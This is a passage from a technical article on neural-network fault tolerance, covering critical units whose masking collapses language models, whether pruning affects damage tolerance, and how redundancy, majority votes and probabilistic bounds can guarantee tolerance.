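Normalisation may be one reason why losing such a number can be so harmful. Models normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, typically by dividing by the square root of the average squared value. For a stream of 300, 1, 1 and 1, the divisor is about 150, so each small number becomes about 0.007. If the 300 is set to 0, the divisor falls to about 0.87 and each small number becomes about 1.15, or 173 times as large. Every later layer then receives input on a scale that did not occur in training.

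The paper argues against this explanation, but its tests leave the question open. With the critical units masked, removing normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time left perplexity between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, but the other layers were still normalising. The paper also reports an average change of exactly zero in the normalisation values after masking. Normalisation is designed to keep its output roughly the same size whatever the input, so this measurement could miss a large change in the input.

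In another test, repeating the masking with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers gave almost identical perplexities, which rules out rounding errors and overflow as the cause. The paper also concludes that the critical units are not outliers in scale. This doesn't follow, because an activation of 300 is just as large in 64-bit as in 16-bit.

### Other rankings and other models

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, the damage depended heavily on how the units were ranked. In three models with 70 billion parameters or more, the researchers masked up to 1,000 units chosen at random, by activation size, or by how strongly the error depended on them. All three methods did far less damage than masking the few units picked by the noise test. The researchers also used the noise test to pick units from the weights that produce the hidden activations. Masking the top 1,000 of these raised the perplexity of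 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 13.5 to 498. The paper classes this as mild, although it is well above the tenfold rise it counts as collapse elsewhere.

Activation size can be a guide to critical units in other models. Lu and colleagues used it alone to find them in LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about images. They asked the model to describe pictures from ten categories, such as dogs and sofas. Masking the same four outputs of the down projection was enough to make it collapse in every category. Two were in the second of the model's 32 layers and two in the second-to-last. For dog pictures, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 14,400. Masking four randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

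InstructBLIP, whose language part has layers of the same size, was much harder to break. Breaking it took from 1,000 masked outputs, for pictures of cars and tables, to 14,400, for pictures of trains. Some of the difference may be due to the search. Lu and colleagues ranked InstructBLIP's units by a combination of activation and gradient, and they note that their method may not find the smallest group that breaks the model.

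Damage to the parts that process images can stop a model from recognizing what a picture shows while leaving its language largely intact. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17–30% of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to cause this failure. In InstructBLIP, masking 0.33–1.63% of the component that links vision to language had the same effect. Language perplexity stayed below 10 in all these tests.

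Perplexity can also fail to show early damage. As Lu and colleagues masked LLaVA's critical units one by one and tested it on car pictures, a score for how well the text matched the image fell from 31 to 21 before perplexity changed much. So how sudden the collapse looks depends partly on the measure used.

Further training doesn't seem to remove the weak points. Losing the same three units crippled both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the base model it was built from, whose perplexity rose from 5.5 to 51,351. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* takes such results as evidence that the weakness lies in the architecture. But a base model and its tuned version share most of their learned structure as well as their architecture, so the weakness could equally have arisen during the original training. Training the same architecture again from different starting weights would help separate the two explanations.

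### Units that matter for one kind of task

Damage can also be serious but narrow. Han and colleagues looked for hidden units that support particular abilities in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

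Each unit's score was the difference between its activations on the two problems multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on the unit. A unit scores zero if it responds differently to 15 and 16 but has no influence on the answer.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They gave the model a different task and replaced those units' activations with their activations on the other problem in the pair. Average accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Language units were the most specialised, since disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points elsewhere. For social reasoning units, accuracy fell by 7.9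 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) set hidden units to zero in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. Removing the top 1% of the units they had identified cut performance on medical tests by 20% on average, and removing the top 5% cut it by 62.6%. Since all the tests were medical, these figures don't show whether removing the units harms medical ability in particular or the models' general ability.

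As with the image networks that lost single classes, an overall accuracy score could easily miss this kind of damage.

### Does zeroing a unit exaggerate its importance?

Losing a few particular units can cripple a large network, as Li and Janson's results for GPT-2-small showed. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a test that multiplied the activations of the critical units by different factors. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

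| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Halving the activations did little harm. Reversing their sign did more, but far less than zeroing them. The size of these activations seems to matter more than their exact values, since reversing the sign should have been disastrous if the exact values carried essential information. This fits the normalisation explanation, because changing 300 to −300 leaves the overall size of the stream the same.

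The paper doesn't test mean ablation, which would help settle the matter. If the critical units have similar activations on most inputs, replacing those activations with their averages might barely harm the model. Zeroing them would then greatly overstate how much information the units carry.

Han and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In their table of accuracy losses, measured in percentage points on tasks from the same domain, zeroing does not consistently exaggerate the loss.

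| Domain | Activation from the paired problem | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Zeroing did more harm than averaging in two domains and less in the other two. Substituting activations from the paired problem did the most harm in all four, because those activations push the model towards a specific wrong answer.

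*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* had to mask 45 units to cripple this same model. Han and colleagues zeroed about 1,770 of the model's hidden units at a time, and accuracy on tasks from other domains fell by less than one point on average. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that a few down-projection outputs can matter more than many hidden units, even ones chosen for their importance.

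Setting outputs to zero is still the right test for dead hardware, but random failures are unlikely to hit a particular critical group. If each output failed independently with a probability of 1%, Qwen2.5-72B would lose all three of its critical outputs once in a million cases. This estimate doesn't apply to deliberate bit-flip attacks, which don't rely on chance.

Random damage can still occasionally be severe. In each of 100 trials reported in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, researchers masked 1,000 random units among those that help produce the hidden activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Average perplexity rose from 17.9 to 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4. Since masking rarely pushes perplexity much below its normal level, a spread that wide means that a minority of the trials caused most of the increase. Masking only ten random units barely changed the average.

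## Does being easy to prune make a network tolerant of damage?

Pruning permanently removes weights, units or layers from a trained network to reduce its size and the computation it needs. Developers can often delete half of a network's weights and lose little accuracy, but they remove the parts that seem to matter least. Random damage affects important and unimportant parts alike, so a network that survives pruning may not survive losing half its weights by accident.

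### How pruning chooses what to remove

The simplest pruning method deletes the weights closest to zero. This can go wrong because a small weight has a large effect if it multiplies a large input. Suppose a unit has two inputs that are always 10 and 1, with weights of 0.2 and 1. Its correct output is 2 + 1 = 3. Deleting the smaller weight lowers the output by 2, while deleting the larger one lowers it by only 1.

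Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, replaced size with saliency, an estimate of how much the network's error rises when a weight is deleted:

s = h·w²/2,

where w is the weight and h is the curvature of the error, or how sharply the error climbs as the weight moves away from its trained value. If the error is half the squared difference between the actual and the correct output, then h in this example is the square of the input.

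| Weight | Input | Curvature h | Saliency | Error after deleting this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula makes three simplifications. It assumes that training has finished, so that a tiny change to any weight no longer affects the error. It ignores every feature of the error's shape except curvature. It also ignores interactions between weights, because including them would have required 6.5 million curvature terms for a network with about 2,600 adjustable numbers. These interactions matter when several weights are deleted. Deleting both weights in the example lowers the output by 3 and raises the error to 4.5, although the two saliencies add up to only 2.5.

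Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by size. Deleting them at random raised it so much that they couldn't draw the curve on the same scale. The saliencies predicted the error well for about the first 30% of deletions. With retraining, the network could lose about 60% of its parameters with almost no change in performance.

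Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor method, accounts for interactions between weights. The paper that describes it, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, states that pruning weights by size often removes the wrong ones.

### From lottery tickets to deleted layers

Interest in pruning revived in 2019, when Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that a pruned network learns faster and better from its original starting weights than from new random ones. Also in 2019, Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that this depends on what is removed. When they removed whole structural parts from image networks, training the smaller network from scratch worked just as well. In those cases, pruning had found a good architecture, and the inherited weights added little.

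Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers developed "one-shot" methods that prune without it. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. In the example above, this gives 2 for the smaller weight and 1 for the larger, so Wanda would correctly delete the larger one. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Other methods remove whole layers, often those whose output most resembles their input.

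### How much can go

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it in several ways, and retrained each version on another 50 billion tokens. Before pruning, the model averaged 68.6% on eight tests of common sense, science and reading, where guessing would score about 34%.

| What they removed | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
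|---|---|---|
| Half the weights, anywhere (Wanda) | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Two weights in every group of four (Wanda) | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Some of the numbers each layer works with | 33.5% | 66.3% |
| Half the layers | 41.5% | 64.4% |

Of the four methods in the table, the one that could remove any individual weight did the least harm before retraining. Removing larger parts need not be much worse. Sheared LLaMA, a method that learns which layers, attention heads and other parts to remove, left the model at 63.3% without retraining. But removing some of the numbers each layer works with reduced the model to chance performance, with a perplexity of more than 36,000. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the state of the residual stream after pruning. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, losing a few critical numbers also did the most harm in the residual stream.

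The scores after retraining are poor evidence of damage tolerance, because a network that has just developed a fault has to run without retraining. They may not even show that the pruned network kept much of what it had learned. A model with half the layers, trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens, scored 66.2%, more than the pruned version. With only two of the 32 layers left, the pruned model scored 48.1% after retraining on 50 billion tokens, and the same layout trained from random weights scored 48.3%.

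Many individual weights can be removed partly because most weights are small. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, studied the pattern that keeps two weights in every four, which some Nvidia chips can process up to twice as fast. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, the two smallest in magnitude in each group of four account for only 13% of the sum of squares, compared with an average of 50% for two picked at random.

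Models also differ in how much pruning they can take. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), the pruning method Wanda, when allowed to remove weights anywhere, raised perplexity from 4.57 to 5.54 for LLaMA-2-13B and from 5.83 to 8.96 for the newer LLaMA-3-8B.

### Which abilities suffer first

Multi-step arithmetic fails long before general fluency does. Qin tested an eight-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 school mathematics problems before and after removing two of every four weights.

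| Version | Perplexity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have nearly the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. They also learned from different data, so the amount of retraining may not explain the whole gap.

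Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several open models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tasks that required it to write an answer. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning, and even training it specifically on such problems raised the score only to 51.5%.

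To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers removed single layers and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama caused large drops in accuracy, although the question needed no written reasoning. Removing certain layers from Qwen caused bracket errors in the code it wrote. Summarising declined much less. So a middle layer that a language model barely needs for ordinary text may still be essential for arithmetic or code.

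Pruning can also reduce accuracy far more in some languages than in others. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Of the questions that the intact model answered correctly both with and without multiple-choice options, the pruned model got 12% in English and 39% in Swahili right only when given the options.

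When pruning made the model answer a question wrongly, the first token of the correct answer had usually dropped only a few places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model correctly answered "Around 1427", while the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" and ranked the first token of the correct answer third. Across nine languages, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its top-ranked token, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A multiple-choice test would miss most of this damage, whether it came from pruning or from a fault.

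### Idle units and redundant units

If only two of a network's ten units affect its output, and both are essential, deleting one unit at random breaks the network 20% of the time. If a developer prunes the other eight, deleting one at random breaks it every time, so pruning appears to have made the network five times as fragile.

Hardware usually doesn't fail by losing exactly one unit, however. Suppose that each unit fails independently with probability p. The network works only if both essential units survive, so the risk of failure is

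1 − (1 − p)²

both before and after pruning. With p = 1%, that is 1.99% in either case. The eight idle units never protected the network. They only made it more likely that a single random deletion would hit something useless.

Redundant units can be pruned too, but unlike idle units, they protect the network from damage. In the two-unit network from the previous section, either D or E is enough to keep the answer at "yes", so a developer could prune E without changing the answer. But the intact network fails only if both units fail, so pruning E raises the probability of failure from p², or 0.01%, to p, or 1%.

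A unit is idle if removing it never matters, whatever else has failed, and redundant if removing it is harmless only while some other unit still works. Either kind can make a network easy to prune, but only redundant units make it tolerant of damage. Accuracy after pruning does not show which kind a network has, because removing a unit of either kind is harmless while the rest of the network is intact.

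Idle parts can even make a network less tolerant of damage if faults do more than switch them off. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit of a stored zero turns it into 2, so a weight that contributed nothing now adds an error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compared networks that took up the same amount of storage and found that those with at least 90% of their weights removed withstood bit flips better than dense ones. In its error model, the total error grows in proportion to the number of active elements.

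### Pruned networks under faults

In an early direct test, Segee and Carter (1991, *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*) trained small networks to compute the sine of a number, then trained others from the same starting weights while removing the least useful unit after every 500 passes through the data. In one typical pair, the unpruned network had 180 weights and the pruned network had 62. They set each weight to zero in turn and measured the increase in error.

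The pruned and full networks were about equally intolerant of damage. In the 180-weight network, losing any one of several weights added an error at least as large as the typical size of the sine wave. Pruning had removed all the small weights, and the remaining ones matched the important weights of the full network almost one for one.

One would expect this if the missing 118 weights had been idle. Suppose six weights are critical in each network. A single random deletion hits one of them 3.3% of the time in the full network and 9.7% of the time in the pruned one. But if every weight fails independently with probability 0.1%, both networks have the same 0.6% risk of losing at least one critical weight. The result doesn't carry over to every network, and Kulakov and colleagues report that Carter and Segee themselves warned of exceptions.

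Later hardware studies count faults differently, so their results can seem to contradict one another. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) flipped between 1 and 2,000 random bits in networks that label each part of an image. It found that random faults in a compressed model had effects like those of targeted faults in an uncompressed one. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) attributes such results to faults in a large model being more likely to hit parameters it doesn't need. As in the ten-unit example, spare parameters reduce the damage from a fixed number of flips, whether they are idle or redundant. But a larger model also occupies more memory, so it should suffer more flips in service.

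Dilution is only part of the explanation. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) also found that bit flips caused more errors after pruning, especially in the two most heavily pruned models. Pruning had removed channels whose weights were mostly near zero, which left a larger share of weights with magnitudes between 1 and 2. Such weights are especially vulnerable in the common 32-bit floating-point format. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 produces a NaN.

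Pruning can help a network tolerate faults that hold weights at zero. *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping* (2021) studied chips on which a pruned weight still occupies a memory cell, so a fault that holds that cell at zero changes nothing. With 30% of the weights pruned and a fault rate of 2.4%, faults reduced accuracy on a task using small photographs by up to two percentage points less than they did without pruning.

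Pruning may also have a real effect that is too small to matter much. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026) injected faults into two image networks intended for use in space, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The share of faults that turned a right answer into a wrong one appeared to grow with heavier pruning, but it stayed below 0.3%.

Dangarikar and Merkel combined pruning with the extra training on altered digits that had made their network less tolerant of faults (see the first section). They removed the smallest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weights and retrained the network. They then set growing shares of the *remaining* weights to zero at random. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs.

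| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights at zero | Standard deviation with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | 70.41% | 31.10 points |
| 20% | 98.35% | 80.89% | 13.83 points |
| 40% | 98.32% | 93.60% | 1.36 points |
| 60% | 98.39% | 89.10% | 7.02 points |
| 80% | 98.33% | 72.36% | 16.96 points |

With 80% of the remaining weights at zero, every version scored between 11% and 13%, close to guessing. On digits altered to mislead the network, the moderately pruned versions again did best at the 40% fault rate.

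The table is weak evidence that moderate pruning improves tolerance. The 23-point gap between no pruning and 40% pruning comes from five runs and is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude only that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. They had expected an increase because a pruned network has fewer weights to hold the same information.

The result is less surprising if the pruned weights were mostly idle, because the remaining weights faced the same fault rate at every level of pruning. If pruning had removed many working backups, the pruned networks should have done worse, although results varied so much between runs that a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The result also depends on counting faults as a share of the remaining weights rather than as a fixed number. Forty percent of the unpruned network's weights is twice as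 many as the most heavily pruned network has left, so giving both networks that many faults would have destroyed the pruned one.

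## How much redundancy does a guarantee of tolerance need?

The experiments described so far show which faults particular networks happened to tolerate. A guarantee specifies in advance which faults a network will withstand, and providing one usually requires redundant units. The number of units needed depends largely on which faults the guarantee covers. Protecting against faults that strike at random takes far fewer than protecting against every possible placement of the same number of faults, including the most damaging one.

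### Triplication and majority vote

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. This was hard because any part added to correct errors can fail too. He started with three copies of each signal and a majority vote, according to *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022).

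If each copy is wrong independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three components each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.03% of the time, assuming the voter that compares their outputs never fails. If the voter also fails 1% of the time, the final result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single component.

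Von Neumann's solution replaces the single voter with three. Nine copies of the component feed the three voters, which pass on their results together as a bundle. The bundle's majority is wrong only if at least two of the three voters give a wrong result, which again happens about 0.03% of the time. A designer can then treat these 12 parts as one component and repeat the procedure. After two rounds, 144 parts replace one component, and the error rate is about one in three million.

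These figures are based on a voter with a single part. Real voters contain several parts, so they fail more often. If the parts' failure rate is above a certain threshold, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes. For formulas built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, Zlokapa and colleagues cite a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 9%. Below the threshold, a designer can make the error as small as desired, and the number of parts grows only slightly faster than the size of the computation.

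All of this depends on the copies failing independently. A power fault that hits every copy defeats the vote, and so does an attacker who damages two of three copies.

### Copying the hidden units

Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, tried to do without a voter. They copied the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, and had the output units add up the signals from all the copies. A faulty copy then does no harm if the healthy ones outweigh it.

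They considered single permanent faults, such as a weight stuck at its highest or lowest value, and proved that complete tolerance of all such faults requires at least three copies. In simulations, complete tolerance usually required far more copies, and the number depended on the task.

A small example shows why. Suppose one hidden unit, with an activation of 1, decides the answer. Its weight to the output is w, and the answer is "yes" if the output is above zero. The memory can hold weights from −1 to 1. With g copies, one of them stuck at −1, the output is (g − 1)w − 1, so the answer stays correct only if

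g > 1 + 1/w.

| Weight w | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 22 |

Three copies are enough only if the original weight is more than half the largest weight the memory can hold. A trained network usually gets some inputs right by only a small margin, and complete tolerance has to cover those inputs too.

Majority voting avoids this problem because a faulty copy has only one vote, however wrong its output, whereas in a sum it can shift the total as far as the hardware permits. Phatak and Koren concluded that three copies with a majority vote were the best way to achieve complete tolerance in most networks.

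Partial tolerance needed much less redundancy. The networks already had a good deal of tolerance without any extra copies, and the first extra copy improved it more than any later one. One possible reason is that if one of g equal copies stops producing output, the network's output loses 1/g of their joint contribution. The first extra copy reduces that loss from 100% to 50%, the second to 33%, and the third only to 25%.

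### Bounds for the worst case

Phatak and Koren had to test their networks to find out how many copies they needed. In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El Mhamdi and Guerraoui calculated a safe number of failures from the weights alone. They assumed that the intact network's output is always within ε′ of the correct value and that the application can accept an error of up to ε, which leaves a margin of ε − ε′ for faults.

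In a network with one hidden layer and activations between 0 and 1, any group of units can fall silent as long as their number is at most

(ε − ε′) / w,

where w is the size of the largest weight from a hidden unit to the output. If ε is 0.1, ε′ is 0.04 and w is 0.01, the network can lose any six units. If w is 0.1, the guarantee doesn't cover even one.

The formula also gives the number of extra units that protection requires. A designer can replace each unit with k copies and divide the outgoing weights by k, which leaves the undamaged network's output unchanged. In the network where w is 0.1, two copies of each unit are enough to tolerate one loss, but tolerating six takes ten copies. A network built with the fewest units that can do its task has no such protection, since by definition it can't do the task with fewer.

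This guarantee covers targeted damage as well as random damage, because it holds whichever units fail. But it is calculated as if every lost unit had the largest weight. If one unit has a weight of 0.1 and 99 others have weights of 0.001, the formula allows no losses at all, although 99 of the 100 possible single losses would barely change the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, but their proof relies on the worst case, in which every failed unit has the largest weight and is fully active.

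Units that send wrong values are more dangerous than silent ones. If nothing limits the size of those values, a single faulty unit can defeat any network, however many spare units it has. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no connection can carry a value larger than C. In a network with several layers, f faults in one layer then change the output by at most

C × f × w × (the growth factors of all later layers, multiplied together).

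Here w is the largest weight into the output, and a layer's growth factor is K × N × v. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, N is the number of working units in the layer, and v is the largest weight into the layer. The total bound is the sum of these amounts over every layer that contains faults.

For the standard S-shaped activation function, K is 1/4. With 100 units per layer and v = 0.1, each layer multiplies the error by up to 2.5. If C is 1 and w is 0.01, a fault in the last of ten layers changes the output by at most 0.01, but the bound for a fault in the first layer is about 38, which is useless when the correct output lies between 0 and 1. With v = 0.02, the growth factor is 0.5, so the bound shrinks with each layer the error passes through. Deep networks with sizeable weights can therefore be far more tolerant than this bound guarantees.

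The bound is also useful in an undamaged network. If a unit can safely lose a few of its inputs, it does not have to wait for the slowest units in the previous layer, because it can treat their missing signals as zeros.

### Guarantees for random failures

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, set the worst case aside and asked how likely a harmful failure is. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if

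P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ δ,

where Δ is the increase in the network's loss (its measure of error) caused by faults. The probability covers both the choice of input and the random faults. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for example, faults may raise the loss by 0.01 or more in at most one case in a thousand. In their fault model, each unit independently falls silent with probability p.

Their simplest example compares two networks of n units, each with an activation of 1. One network averages all the units, while the other copies the first unit and ignores the rest. Both output 1 when intact. The table includes results for both with n = 100 and p = 0.01, and for a third network in which one unit supplies half the output and the other 99 share the rest.

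| Network | Average drop in output | Standard deviation | Chance of a drop of 0.06 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal units | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| One unit supplies half | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1% |
| One unit supplies everything | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |

The average drop is always 0.01. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues give it opposite signs in their two cases, but the output falls in both.) The spread is ten times as large when the network depends on one unit. The middle row shows that 99 extra units help little if the network still relies too heavily on one.

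For more complicated networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use an approximation. Let cᵢ be the change in the output when unit i falls silent, as estimated from the gradient. Then

mean error ≈ p Σcᵢ and variance ≈ p Σcᵢ².

In the network of 100 equal units, each cᵢ is −0.01, so the variance is 0.01 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01. When one unit supplies half the output, the variance is about 25 times as large.

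This calculation is related to the effective number of units that Sager and colleagues measured, (Σc)² / Σc². Applied to the changes cᵢ, their formula gives 100 for the equal network and about four for the network of 100 units in which one unit supplies half the total change. The spread of the error in that second network is therefore about the same as in a network of four equal units.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that finding the exact mean is NP-hard, but the approximation takes about as long as running the network once. They turn it into a guarantee with Chebyshev's inequality, a general rule about how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean. The chance that the error reaches ε is at most

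variance / (ε − mean error)².

For the equal network and ε = 0.06, this gives 0.0001 / 0.05², or 4%. The true chance is about 0.05%, so the guarantee is correct but roughly 75 times too high. To prove this way that the chance is at most 0.05%, the designer would need 8,000 units instead of 100.

Adding units reduces the spread of the error but not its mean. If the mean error alone exceeds ε, widening the network will not help, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues' procedure classifies the goal as infeasible. They also show that in a fully trained network, the mean increase in loss, averaged over the training inputs, is close to zero when faults are rare, because small increases and decreases cancel out. The mean increase for a particular input can still be large.

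### Where to put the extra units

A wide layer cannot make up for a narrow one. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the total variance is roughly

Σ Cₗpₗ / nₗ,

where nₗ is the number of units in layer l, pₗ is their failure probability, and Cₗ measures how sensitive the output is to that layer. For a fixed total number of units, the variance is lowest when each layer's width is proportional to √(pₗCₗ).

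For example, a designer may have 100 units to divide between two layers that are equally sensitive and equally likely to fail. If Cₗpₗ is 1 for both layers, an even split gives a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. A split of 90 and 10 gives 0.11, and a split of 99 and 1 gives 1.01. If one layer is four times as sensitive as the other, it should have twice as many units.

This rule concerns random failures. It distributes units among layers according to their average sensitivity but doesn't ensure that the units within a layer are equally important.

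### Repetition with a median

Making failures very rare by widening a network takes many units, because doubling the number of units only halves the proven chance of failure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore widen the network only until the chance of an error above ε is below one third. Then they run several copies of the network and take the median, or middle, output. One wildly wrong copy shifts the median much less than it can shift an average. The median's error exceeds ε only if the errors of at least half the copies do, so taking the median works like a majority vote for numerical outputs.

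They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.009 and δ = 0.00001. The procedure produced a network with 500 units in its first hidden layer and required 20 copies of it, for a total of 10,000 first-layer units.

However, the calculation behind the number of copies is too optimistic. If one network exceeds the limit with probability δ, the probability that the median of R copies exceeds it is given as δ × e⁻ᴿ in the main text and as less than (1/3)^(R/2) in the supplement. For three copies that each exceed the limit one third of the time, these formulas give 1.7% and 19%. The median exceeds the limit when at least two of the three copies do, and the exact probability of that is 7/27, or 26%. The supplement's formula covers only one particular group of copies that exceed the limit and leaves out the other possible groups.

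The difference grows with the number of copies. If each of 20 copies exceeds the limit one third of the time, at least ten exceed it in 9% of cases, rather than one in 100,000. Lowering the rate to one in 100,000 would take about 160 copies. Twenty are enough if each copy exceeds the limit no more than about 10% of the time, which may have been true of the MNIST network. The paper's experiment checked the Chebyshev guarantee, which applies to a single copy.

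The median keeps its main advantage after this correction. Each additional group of copies still cuts the chance of failure by a roughly constant factor, so very strong guarantees remain practical as long as the copies fail independently. The protection is weaker against an attacker because all the copies have the same weak points, so someone who finds a critical unit in one copy can also find it in the other 19.

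### What the probabilistic guarantee assumes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed their method for neuromorphic hardware, in which each unit is a separate physical component. They assume that units fail independently, each with a probability of around 0.01% to 0.1%, and that each layer has at least about 100 units. They also assume smooth activation functions. The approximation can fail for the activation function in the first section's three-unit example, a common kind that has a sharp corner at zero.

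The strongest assumption behind the guarantee is that neighbouring units in a layer compute similar things, so that a wider layer is a finer-grained version of a narrower one. Then no unit has an outsized influence, and each one matters less as the layer grows. Copying every unit exactly satisfies this assumption but wastes units, because some need backups more than others.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such networks. On MNIST, as networks got wider, the influence of individual units fell too slowly for the theorem to apply. El-Mhamdi and colleagues fixed this with a training penalty that made neighbouring units more alike, but accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. They note that this drop may be avoidable. On a data set of house prices, networks trained without the penalty behaved as the theory requires.

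The variance formula can be useful even where the guarantee doesn't hold. In one experiment, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks of about 100 units with different amounts of dropout, then silenced 5% of the first layer's units at random, which is at least 50 times the failure rate they assume. When used to rank the networks by how much dropout they had received, the formula put only 3.6% of the pairs in the wrong order. A worst-case bound similar to the one in *When Neurons Fail* misordered 24.8% of the pairs when used to estimate the mean error and 31.7% when used to estimate the variance. The theorem's own estimate of the mean did worst, misordering 40.8%.

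They also compared three larger image networks on a single image, with p = 0.01, and found that those with wider layers were more tolerant. One image is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the theory.

Language models with critical neurons appear to violate the theorem's assumption that no unit has outsized influence, because losing three outputs from a layer of thousands can raise perplexity a thousandfold or more. The gradient may not reveal these outputs, since it estimates the effect of small changes and the collapse in those models was sudden. This is an inference, because El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not test language models. It suggests that the theorem could not certify such a model from its number of units alone.

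### Redundancy through error-correcting codes

Zlokapa and colleagues asked whether a neural network could meet von Neumann's standard, in which every part is unreliable, including the parts that correct errors. They first considered units that sometimes output zero by mistake. Since units carry numbers instead of yes-or-no signals, they replaced the majority vote with the median of three. Four units can compute the median of three positive numbers a, b and c:

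x = max(0, a − b)

y = max(0, c − a + x)

z = max(0, b − c + x)

median = max(0, a + b − c + y − z)

If the correct value is 5 and the third copy has failed, then a = 5, b = 5 and c = 0. This gives x = 0, y = 0 and z = 5, so the median is 5 + 5 − 0 + 0 − 5 = 5. The four units can also fail, so the design repeats the correction at several levels, as von Neumann's does. If each unit's failure rate is below a threshold, which was about 3.72% in simulations, adding levels can make the error as small as desired.

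A guarantee of tolerance needs a lot of redundancy. Von Neumann's layout uses nine copies of each unit and three voters. If each voter contains four units, one level of redundancy replaces every original unit with 21, and two levels replace it with 441.

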